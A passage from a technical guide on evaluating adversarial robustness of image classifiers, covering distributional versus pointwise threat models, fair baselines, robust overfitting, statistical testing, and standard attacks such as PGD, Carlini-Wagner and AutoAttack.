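average of max ℓ(θ; z) over c(z, zᵢ) ≤ ρ  ≤  max of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; z) ] over W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ  ≤  γρ + E_P[ φ_γ(θ; z) ]

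where the zᵢ are the test images and P gives them equal weight. The expression on the right is a certificate, valid for any γ ≥ 0. A certificate against the shared budget therefore also covers pointwise attacks at the same radius. The first inequality holds for the error rate too, since the argument does not depend on the loss.

Evaluators can catch a failed W2 attack by checking whether it leaves higher accuracy than a pointwise attack with the same budget. Bai and colleagues averaged results over leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of pointwise attacks, left 57.66% accuracy at 8/255 in L∞. The best possible attack with a W2 budget of 8/255 must leave no more than that. Their W2 attack left 61.32% with cross-entropy and 79.00% with DLR, the loss from which they derived ReDLR, so both versions missed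 errors within their budget. With ReDLR, the same attack left 45.46%.

The inequality compares two attacks on one network, so the two threat models can still rank different networks differently. Suppose network A has four test images at distances 1, 1, 28 and 28 from misclassification, network B has all four at distance 5, and the budget is 4. A pointwise attacker fools two of A's images and none of B's, so A keeps 50% accuracy and B keeps 100%. A W1 attacker can move the images by an average of 4 units each, which gives it 16 units to share among them. Against A, it uses 2 units to fool the two nearest images and 14 to move half the probability mass of a third, which leaves 37.5% accuracy. Against B, 16 units are enough to fool 3.2 images, which leaves 20%, so A ranks higher under the distributional threat model.

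Pointwise accuracy at ε depends only on how many images lie further than ε from an error. Distributional accuracy also depends on how large a perturbation is needed to fool each image, both within ε and beyond it. A training method can therefore improve distributional accuracy by pushing already safe images further from the boundary, which does not change pointwise accuracy at ε.

Results on real networks can also diverge between threat models, so an evaluation that reports only one can miss a trade-off. When Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five networks against a W2 adversary in 2025, accuracy under the W2 attack rose for all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. Accuracy under the pointwise attack rose for two and fell for the other three, by 1.43 to 3.05 points. Those three had originally been trained on large additional datasets, while the fine-tuning used only CIFAR-10 images, which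 may explain part of the loss.

### Checking for a hidden increase in the budget

A method can also gain an advantage if its training adversary exceeds the nominal budget. On CIFAR-10, the average L∞ distance of UDR's perturbations rose from 0.031 (8/255) to about 0.034, while PGD-AT's stayed within 0.031. UDR's better results might therefore have come from training against larger perturbations.

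To test this, Bui and colleagues retrained PGD-AT with ε = 0.034 and ε = 0.037. The first value matches UDR's average distance. The second is larger than UDR's largest pixel changes at the end of training, which were at most about 0.0345, so the control covers matching by the maximum as well as by the mean. They attacked all the networks with PGD at six budgets:

| Attack budget | PGD-AT trained at 0.031 | PGD-AT trained at 0.034 | PGD-AT trained at 0.037 | UDR trained at 0.031 |
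|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.0% | 46.7% | 44.9% | 48.9% |
| 10/255 | 33.7% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 36.4% |
| 12/255 | 23.7% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 26.3% |
| 14/255 | 15.2% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| 16/255 | 9.5% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| 20/255 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Average gain over the first column | | 0.75 points | −0.07 points | 3.08 points |

Raising PGD-AT's ε to 0.034 produced about a quarter of UDR's average gain, and raising it further produced none. Bui and colleagues also tried PGD-AT at 16/255 and with an ε that gradually rose or fell between 8/255 and 16/255 during training, but none of these versions outperformed UDR. These results are good evidence that a uniformly larger training radius does not explain most of UDR's advantage under this attack.

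Sharing the budget may not explain UDR's gain in accuracy, because UDR's adversary also searches without a projection step. It therefore takes a different path from an adversary that projects, even when both move images about as far. A more informative control would keep UDR's search but hold the penalty γ fixed, so that one image's movement could no longer affect another's. If accuracy stayed the same, the shared budget would not be responsible for the gain.

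The control also uses only PGD. If UDR makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them, retraining PGD-AT at a larger ε cannot reveal this. The control covers only the PGD-AT version of UDR on CIFAR-10, so it does not show whether larger budgets explain the gains over TRADES and MART, or those on other datasets.

### Accuracy over a range of budgets

Testing at a single ε can miss much of the difference between two networks. In the four-image example, B beats A under a pointwise budget of 4, but at 6 B's accuracy falls to 0% while A still has 50%. This also happens in practice. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 defence that is more accurate than PGD-AT under white-box attacks at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. WRM likewise does better than its rivals at small budgets and worse at large ones.

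Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget and continuing until accuracy reaches zero. With a perfect pointwise attack, accuracy at ε is the share of images whose distance to misclassification is greater than ε. The curve crosses 50% at the median distance, another common summary of robustness. The curve is also enough to calculate the worst case under a shared budget, provided it extends far enough past the average budget. In the five-image example from the first section, the W1 attacker had an average budget of 8 but moved one image by 16 and half of another by 20.

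A useful set of budgets starts at zero, includes the training ε and continues to at least twice that value. The larger budgets show whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses just beyond the training limit. On MNIST, for example, PGD-AT and its UDR version had similar accuracy at the training budget of 0.3 (94.0% and 94.3%), but at 0.375 PGD-AT fell to 6.8% and the UDR version to 79.2%. This gap could also arise if the UDR adversary drifted well past 0.3 during training. Retraining PGD-AT on MNIST at 0.35 and 0.4 would test this.

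Robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because every change allowed at a small budget is still allowed at a larger one. Once an attack fools an image, the evaluator can count that image as fooled at all larger budgets. The uncorrected curve is still worth reporting, since a rise means the attack has failed and may be a sign of gradient masking. In an extreme case from *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests image classifiers for use in elections, one network's accuracy under attack was 0 at ε = 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. Its robust accuracy at 255/255 must also be 0, since the attacker could reuse the images found at 64/255.

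When the perturbation budget is too large, accuracy under attack stops measuring robustness because the altered image no longer shows what its label describes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ attacker can move every pixel towards mid-grey by ε, which reduces the largest possible contrast from 1 to 1 − 2ε. About 94% of the contrast range remains at ε = 8/255, and 40% remains at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

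A classifier has to give that grey image a single label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, no classifier can exceed 10% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. A higher score proves that the attack failed. Smaller budgets can also rule out perfect robust accuracy. If two images from different classes are an L∞ distance d apart, an attacker with ε = d/2 can move both to the midpoint between them, and the classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

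Sinha and colleagues report an average L2 norm of 9.21 for MNIST images, which is also the average L2 distance from a digit to a completely black image. An L2 attacker with a budget near 9 can therefore erase many digits entirely. Accuracy at such budgets is a poor measure of robustness, although plotting it may still help expose a weak attack.

An attacker with a shared budget can destroy individual images even when the average perturbation is small. Turning an image uniformly grey takes an L∞ distance of at most 0.5, about 16 times an average allowance of 8/255. Under W1, an attacker could therefore grey out about 6% of the test set by leaving the other images unchanged. Under W2, the share falls to about 0.4%. Reports of shared-budget attacks should give the largest individual distances as well as the average.

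## Choosing datasets, baselines and sample sizes

Most robustness experiments on images use one of four datasets, each with a usual L∞ budget. The table below lists the datasets and budgets, along with the top RobustBench scores for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RobustBench has no leaderboard for MNIST.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Test images | Usual L∞ budget | Leading score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
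| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | 0.3 | no list |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | 8/255 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 10,000 | 8/255 | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 5,000 of 50,000 | 4/255 | 62.12% |

### What each dataset can show

MNIST is the easiest of the four. Most of its pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), and an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 or lower a white one only to 0.7. A network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes almost the whole attack. Rounding does not work on photographs, because their pixel values span the full range. It also gives less protection against L2 attacks, which can push a few pixels past 0.5.

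Success on MNIST has not reliably predicted success on harder datasets. Bui and colleagues found that PGD-AT had 88.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on MNIST but only 42.5% on CIFAR-10. Their UDR version of PGD-AT raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST by an average of 31.6 points over six attack budgets from 0.3 to 0.425. This was about ten times its average gain on CIFAR-10. WRM also did well on MNIST at first, but on CIFAR-10 it was less robust than PGD-AT at similar clean accuracy. MNIST is still useful for ruling out methods, and for experiments that need dozens of training runs, because small networks train on it in minutes.

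CIFAR-10 has the most results to compare with, but even a perfect method could not reach 100% accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small human study that about 10% of the images altered by AutoAttack no longer fit their original label. The paper's scaling laws, which predict accuracy from model size, data and compute, also level off near 90%.

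CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so it has only 500 training images per class. Testing on it shows whether a gain persists when each class has fewer images and the classes are more alike. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses it for its main comparison, partly out of concern that CIFAR-10 may not be representative enough for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser.

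ImageNet is the closest to practical use but requires by far the most compute, which is why RobustBench attacks only 5,000 of its 50,000 validation images. Each image has 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Shifting all of them by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for a shift of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Image size matters particularly for WRM because it penalizes the squared L2 distance. At the same γ, the same shift per pixel incurs a penalty 49 times as large on ImageNet, so a γ tuned on CIFAR-10 cannot simply be reused.

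To compare results under both threat models, an evaluator can use any of the three harder datasets, since Le and colleagues ran their shared-budget attacks on all of them.

Some papers use smaller perturbation budgets than usual. Bui and colleagues set ε to 0.01 on CIFAR-100, about 2.6/255, which is less than a third of the customary 8/255. Their PGD-AT network kept 39.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.68% for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT. The best UDR network on CIFAR-100 scored 48.5%, nearly six points above the RobustBench leader, but the two figures are not comparable because the leader was tested at about three times the budget.

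### Where the RobustBench leaders stand

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on networks that researchers submit. It ranks them by their best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack score if someone has found a stronger attack. Its entry rules ask for networks with non-zero input gradients, no randomness in their predictions and no optimisation loop inside the classifier. Networks that break these rules can defeat standard attacks without being robust.

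In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was from the 2024 scaling-law paper, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It is a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers, 16 times the standard width) trained with 300 million synthetic images. The runner-up adds a filtering step called MeanSparse to the same network. It scores higher on AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the filter reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench network is from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, with 42.66%.

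*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.12% as the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet. The network with that score also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower its score too.

RobustBench's lists lag behind published work. When Bunzel surveyed them in July 2026, the newest network dated from 2024, although *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already reported AutoAttack scores of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 71.0% with a model of about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images.

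None of the titles or notes on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists describes a distributionally robust method. This is weak evidence against such methods, because researchers choose whether to submit their networks and the top places depend heavily on data and computing power. Wu and colleagues, for instance, trained their networks with TRADES, a method from 2019. A new training method that beats PGD-AT and TRADES with the same resources can be an improvement even if it scores far below 73.71%.

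### The baselines a fair comparison needs

A plainly trained network belongs in every comparison because it helps check the attack and shows how much clean accuracy the defence loses. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of RobustBench's plainly trained WideResNet-28-10 from 94.78% to 0.0%, so an attack at 8/255 that leaves such a network with much accuracy is probably faulty. Bunzel calculated the loss of clean accuracy for the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. Where a plain result for exactly the same architecture was available, the average loss under the L∞ budgets was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

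The robust baselines should include PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Besides perturbing the inputs, AWP shifts the network's weights slightly before each update, in the direction that raises the adversarial loss. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change a little. AWP can be added to other training methods, and the UDR framework also covers it.

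No single baseline is the strongest everywhere. *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists AutoAttack scores for WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10: 53.90% for AWP, 53.40% for TRADES, 51.69% for PGD-AT and 51.10% for MART. On CIFAR-100, PGD-AT scores higher than TRADES (27.86% against 25.94%). The order can also depend on the network. When Li and colleagues trained the baselines on CIFAR-10 themselves, PGD-AT was slightly ahead of TRADES on a ResNet-18 (48.04% against 47.63%) but behind on the smaller MobileNet-V2 (45.11% against 46.51%). A method that beats only one baseline on one network may therefore win because of the choice of baseline or network.

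The strength of a baseline matters as much as which method it uses. The next table lists CIFAR-10 results for PGD-AT, all under AutoAttack at about 8/255. One result comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), which used early stopping.

| PGD-AT network | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | ResNet | 86.4% | 42.5% |
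| Original 2018 version, on RobustBench | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.17% | 51.69% |
| Rice and colleagues, on RobustBench | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |

The scores span almost 11 points, and two networks with the same architecture differ by 7.7 points. In Bui and colleagues' experiments, UDR raised PGD-AT from 42.5% to 44.8%, which is still below Li and colleagues' ordinary PGD-AT network. An improvement over a weak baseline may disappear once the baseline is well trained. This comparison doesn't show that UDR is useless, because the networks and training settings differ, and Bui and colleagues' PGD-AT also trains on clean images.

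### Equal data, training time and tuning

Wu and colleagues raised a model's accuracy under attack by 17 points by changing its training data, while keeping the method and architecture the same. The model was a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, it was 56.9% accurate under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images came from a generative model, the transformer's accuracy was 73.8%.

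Training time and model size had smaller effects. Training for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised the network's AutoAttack score from 71.31% to 72.52%. A larger transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. Each of these changes raised the score by about as much as a new training objective typically does.

However, using the same settings for every method can make a comparison unfair. When Wu and colleagues switched the transformer from the Lion optimiser to stochastic gradient descent, its clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 75.06%, while a WideResNet scored about the same with Lion (67.42%) as with stochastic gradient descent (67.31%). The transformer also did best with a TRADES weight β of 3, whereas 5 is best for WideResNets. Experimenters should therefore give each method the same amount of tuning, rather than tuning one and copying its settings to the others.

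*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined settings that papers often leave unexplained, such as batch size, label smoothing and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero during training). It found that earlier papers had used inconsistent values, and that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Methods often differ by less than that. The project's code page, *Bag of Tricks for AT* (2021), lists a retuned TRADES network with 54.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.04% for the original on the same architecture.

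Unequal tuning can create an apparent gain even when the settings make no difference. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 equally good settings of a new method, and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of the 20 will, on average, score almost 0.4 points above the typical one. Distributionally robust methods are prone to this problem because they add settings. UDR, for example, has a temperature and a step size for its penalty, which PGD-AT does not have.

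The methods being compared should also use the same number of steps in the training attack. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a 10-step adversary takes about 11 times as much computation per update as plain training. More steps also usually produce a stronger adversary. Bui and colleagues used the same number of steps for UDR and its baselines, 40 on MNIST. A method that fine-tunes an existing robust network, such as that of Bai and colleagues, should be compared with the same network after an equal number of extra epochs of PGD-AT or TRADES. Otherwise, the extra training could explain the gain.

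### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Experimenters have to decide which checkpoint, or saved version of the network, to test. In plain training the last one is usually close to the best. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues found that accuracy under attack on the test images jumps when the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) first drops, then declines for the rest of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting. The table gives their PGD results for L∞ training, with the final figures averaged over the last five epochs.

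| Dataset | Budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The effect also occurs with L2 training, though on CIFAR-10 the drop was only 2.7 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same spike and decline in newer experiments on CIFAR-10.

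Robust overfitting distorted the comparison between PGD-AT and TRADES. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which seemed a large improvement over PGD-AT. Rice and colleagues showed that this result depended on using an early checkpoint. In their own TRADES run, accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. PGD-AT's best checkpoint, chosen the same way, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack, slightly more than TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains over PGD-AT.

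A distributionally robust method could benefit from the same confusion. If its penalty slowed robust overfitting, the method would beat PGD-AT at the end of a long run, but early stopping might give PGD-AT the same benefit without the penalty. Reporting both the best and the final checkpoints for every method would reveal this.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test set is a form of cheating, even when every method does it. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck, and the method with the most variable scores gains the most. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images as a validation set and picking the checkpoint that did best on those. The chosen ResNet-18 had 53.1% accuracy under attack on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set itself. *Catastrophic Overfitting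 is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows this practice, running a 10-step PGD attack on validation images after every epoch and AutoAttack only on the chosen network.

With distributionally robust training, validating with a pointwise attack may select a different checkpoint than validating with a shared-budget attack. An evaluator who reports accuracy under both attacks should therefore fix the selection rule in advance and apply it to every method. Picking a separate checkpoint for each attack would credit the method with a combination of scores that no single network has.

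### Comparing two networks on the same images

AutoAttack is slow, so many papers run it on only part of the test set. Bui and colleagues' figures of 42.5% for PGD-AT and 44.8% for its UDR version come from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Whether the 2.3-point difference could be due to the choice of images depends on its standard error, the typical size of such chance variation. If each network had faced its own random sample of 1,000 images, this would be

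√(0.425 × 0.575/1000 + 0.448 × 0.552/1000) = 0.022

or 2.2 points. The difference is then only about one standard error (z = 1.0), and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 6.6 points.

This calculation wastes information if both networks faced the same images. Some images are easy for both networks and some are hard for both, and neither kind says anything about which network is better. Only the images on which they disagree matter. The two scores do not reveal how many there are, so suppose there are about 150, divided as follows:

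| | PGD-AT correct | PGD-AT wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDR correct | 361 | 87 | 448 |
| UDR wrong | 64 | 488 | 552 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

If the networks were equally robust, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, which is the idea behind McNemar's test. The difference between heads and tails in 151 tosses has a standard deviation of √151, or about 12.3. The actual difference is 87 − 64 = 23, so z = 23/√151 ≈ 1.9. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold.

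The answer depends strongly on the assumed number of disagreements. With 61, z would be 2.9. If the networks made unrelated errors, they would disagree on about 492 images and z would be 1.0, the same as in the unpaired calculation. Papers should therefore publish the number of disagreements or, better still, the result for every image.

If the same proportions held on all 10,000 test images, z would be 5.9, which would settle the matter. Detecting a true 2.3-point difference at the 5% level with 80% probability would take about 2,200 images with the paired test, assuming 15% disagreement, and about 7,300 without pairing. Detecting a true one-point difference would take almost 12,000 images even with pairing, more than CIFAR-10's test set contains.

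Many reported gains are smaller than that. The distillation method of Li and colleagues, which trains a small network to imitate a larger robust one, beat the strongest competing method by 0.44 to 0.72 points in four comparisons. With 10,000 images and 15% disagreement, those margins would have z values between 1.1 and 1.9. The evidence is stronger because all four comparisons favor the method, but none would be convincing alone.

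Scores from part of a test set are also hard to compare with published ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested networks on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. For a network with 70% accuracy, the score on a random quarter of the test set typically differs from the full-set score by about 0.8 points, so sampling alone could produce such a gap. Comparisons within the paper are safer because every network was tested on the same images.

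These formulas assume that the result for one image does not affect the result for another, which is false when the attacker has a shared budget. One solution is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 10,000 images at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the worst allocation of the budget for each draw. The spread of the resulting accuracies estimates the standard error. Using the same draws for both networks preserves the pairing. The bootstrap is quick once an attack has estimated each image's distance to misclassification, because only the allocation has to be repeated.

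No sample size can correct for a weak attack, however: a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained with the same method but different seeds will differ, because the seed is the number that determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the random starting points of the attacks. A paired test on two networks can show that one is more robust than the other, but not that the training method caused the difference. With enough test images, the test would also detect a difference between two PGD-AT networks trained with different seeds.

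Measuring variation between seeds requires training each method several times. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports an AutoAttack score of 50.45% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. All four networks were tested on the same images, so the 0.20 reflects only differences in training. The standard error from sampling 10,000 test images is larger, about 0.5 points, and measures how much the score depends on which images were sampled.

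If two methods each had a standard deviation of 0.20 points across runs, the difference between a single run of each would have a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Averaging four runs of each would reduce it to 0.14. A gain of 2.3 points would be far too large for this variation to explain, but a gain of 0.4 points from single runs could be due to chance. The spread has to be measured for each method, because a method with a learned penalty, such as UDR, may not be as stable as PGD-AT.

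Some methods vary much more between runs. The same 2026 paper studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a weaker attack that needs less computation. This training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. (Robust overfitting is a different, gradual failure.) The paper's basic method failed in half its runs, so someone who trained it once would have had an even chance of missing the problem. With a safeguard added, the method succeeded in all four runs. That is encouraging, but a method that fails half the time would also succeed four times in a row in one case out of 16.

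## Running the standard white-box attacks

The standard white-box attacks all use the input gradient, but they differ in the number and size of their steps and in the loss they are designed to raise. These choices can change a network's measured accuracy by several percentage points, which is as much as most new training methods gain.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

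x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(θ; x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one, so the steepness of the slope has no effect. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no change within an L∞ limit of ε would raise it more than FGSM's. FGSM made one early network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the loss of a deep network curves, so the slope at the original image may not accurately predict the loss further away.

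Iterated FGSM takes smaller steps of size α. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and clips each pixel value to keep it within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls this a simple refinement that gives better results than a single step.

PGD, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used for adversarial training, adds a random start:

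x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ℓ(θ; x_t, y)) )

The projection Π replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. Under L∞, this is the same clipping as in iterated FGSM. Under L2, the attack steps a distance α along the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. Random starts let an evaluator run PGD several times on the same image and increase the loss along different paths.

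An example image has two pixel values, (0.6, 0.4). A linear classifier labels it correctly when the margin m = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.55 is positive, and here the margin is 0.25. The attack uses ε = 0.1 in L∞ and α = 0.08, and its random start adds (0.04, −0.06). With two labels, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)) and its gradient is (−2, 1)/(1 + e^m).

| Stage | Point | Margin | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
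| Random start | (0.64, 0.34) | 0.39 | (−0.81, 0.40) |
| After step 1 | (0.56, 0.42) | 0.15 | (−0.93, 0.46) |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.48, 0.50) | −0.09 | |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.50, 0.50) | −0.05 | |

Each step subtracts 0.08 from the first value and adds 0.08 to the second. Step 2 takes the first value to 0.48, which is 0.12 below the original, so the projection returns it to 0.50. The margin is still negative, so the attack has succeeded. PGD does better than FGSM only when the slopes of the margin change. A linear classifier's slopes are constant, so FGSM would have reached the same point in one step.

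With an L2 budget of 0.1, the attack would fail. The most effective direction is (−2, 1)/√5, and moving 0.1 along it lowers the margin by about 0.224, leaving 0.026. The nearest misclassified point is 0.25/√5 ≈ 0.112 away. We can be certain of this only because the classifier is linear.

### Carlini-Wagner: a distance instead of a budget

The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, also from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error. In its L2 form, it looks for the change δ that minimises

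‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( z_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(x′), −κ )

where z_i is the network's score for label i. The function f falls as the best wrong label catches up with the true one, and a positive κ asks for a wrong answer with some confidence. This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label will do. The constant c sets how much an error is worth compared with a short distance. A full C&W attack searches for c separately for each image, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the smallest successful change.

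Fixing c makes the result hard to interpret because it then depends partly on the scale of the classifier's scores. In the two-pixel example with κ = 0, the minimum reaches the decision boundary only if c is at least 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.1, where 5 is the squared length of the slope vector (2, −1). With c = 0.05, the attack stops halfway and fails, although a misclassified point lies 0.112 away. Multiplying both of the classifier's scores by 10 doesn't change its predictions or its distances to misclassification, but it lowers the smallest sufficient c to 0.01, so the attack with c = 0.05 succeeds.

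When a C&W attack has no distance limit, its success rate does not directly give accuracy at a given ε. Suppose it succeeds on all four test images, at L2 distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. Its success rate is 100%, but accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 50%. Accuracy can be calculated by recording the distance for every image, counting it as infinite if the attack fails and zero if the model already misclassifies the clean image. Accuracy under attack at ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. The distance should be measured in the norm that the attack minimises, because L∞ distances from an L2 attack can greatly overstate robustness.

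*Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) reports its C&W attack in a usable form, giving the number of searches over c (10), the number of iterations (500), and the average distances. It also states that more iterations did not shorten the distances.

Some papers use "CW" for a different attack that has a budget. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for example, it means 20 steps of PGD within 8/255, with the C&W margin as the loss. Xu, Zhang and colleagues call this version PGDCW in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022). You can read PGDCW results as accuracy at the stated ε.

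### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss as two reasons why it overestimates robustness. They combined improved versions of PGD with two existing attacks to form AutoAttack, which needs no tuning.

**Auto-PGD** chooses its own step size. Each update first takes an ordinary projected gradient step to a point z_{t+1}, then mixes in some of the previous movement:

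x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + 0.75(z_{t+1} − x_t) + 0.25(x_t − x_{t−1}) )

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range for a pixel. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found has not improved since then.

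After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point found so far. In a 100-step attack, the checkpoint formula gives steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its initial step size past step 22 only if it raised the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. It explores the permitted region with large steps early on, then refines the best point with smaller ones.

**The losses** are cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). The gradient of cross-entropy is

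(p_y − 1)∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i∇z_i

where p_i is the predicted probability of label i. When p_y is very close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0, and rounding can make the computed gradient exactly 0. DLR avoids this by comparing scores directly:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves DLR unchanged. On correctly classified images it equals the ReDLR loss used in Wasserstein fine-tuning, but it does not become flat after an error. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at a chosen wrong label t:

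targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The choice of loss affects the strength of the attack more than the step-size rule does. Across 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best fixed-step version of PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack. Like C&W, FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step it approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on that surface, with a bias towards the original image. Once it has crossed the real boundary, it steps back towards the original and looks for a closer error. AutoAttack counts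 FAB as successful if the smallest change found is within ε.

**Square Attack** (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack that uses only the network's scores. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels by the full perturbation budget and keeps the change if the true label's lead over the best wrong label shrinks. The squares get smaller on a preset schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes. The attack uses no gradients, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

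Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes through the network that AutoAttack needs for an image that survives every attack:

| Component | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps, untargeted | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 target labels | 900 | 900 |
| FAB | 100 steps for each of 9 target labels | 1,827 | 900 |
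| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
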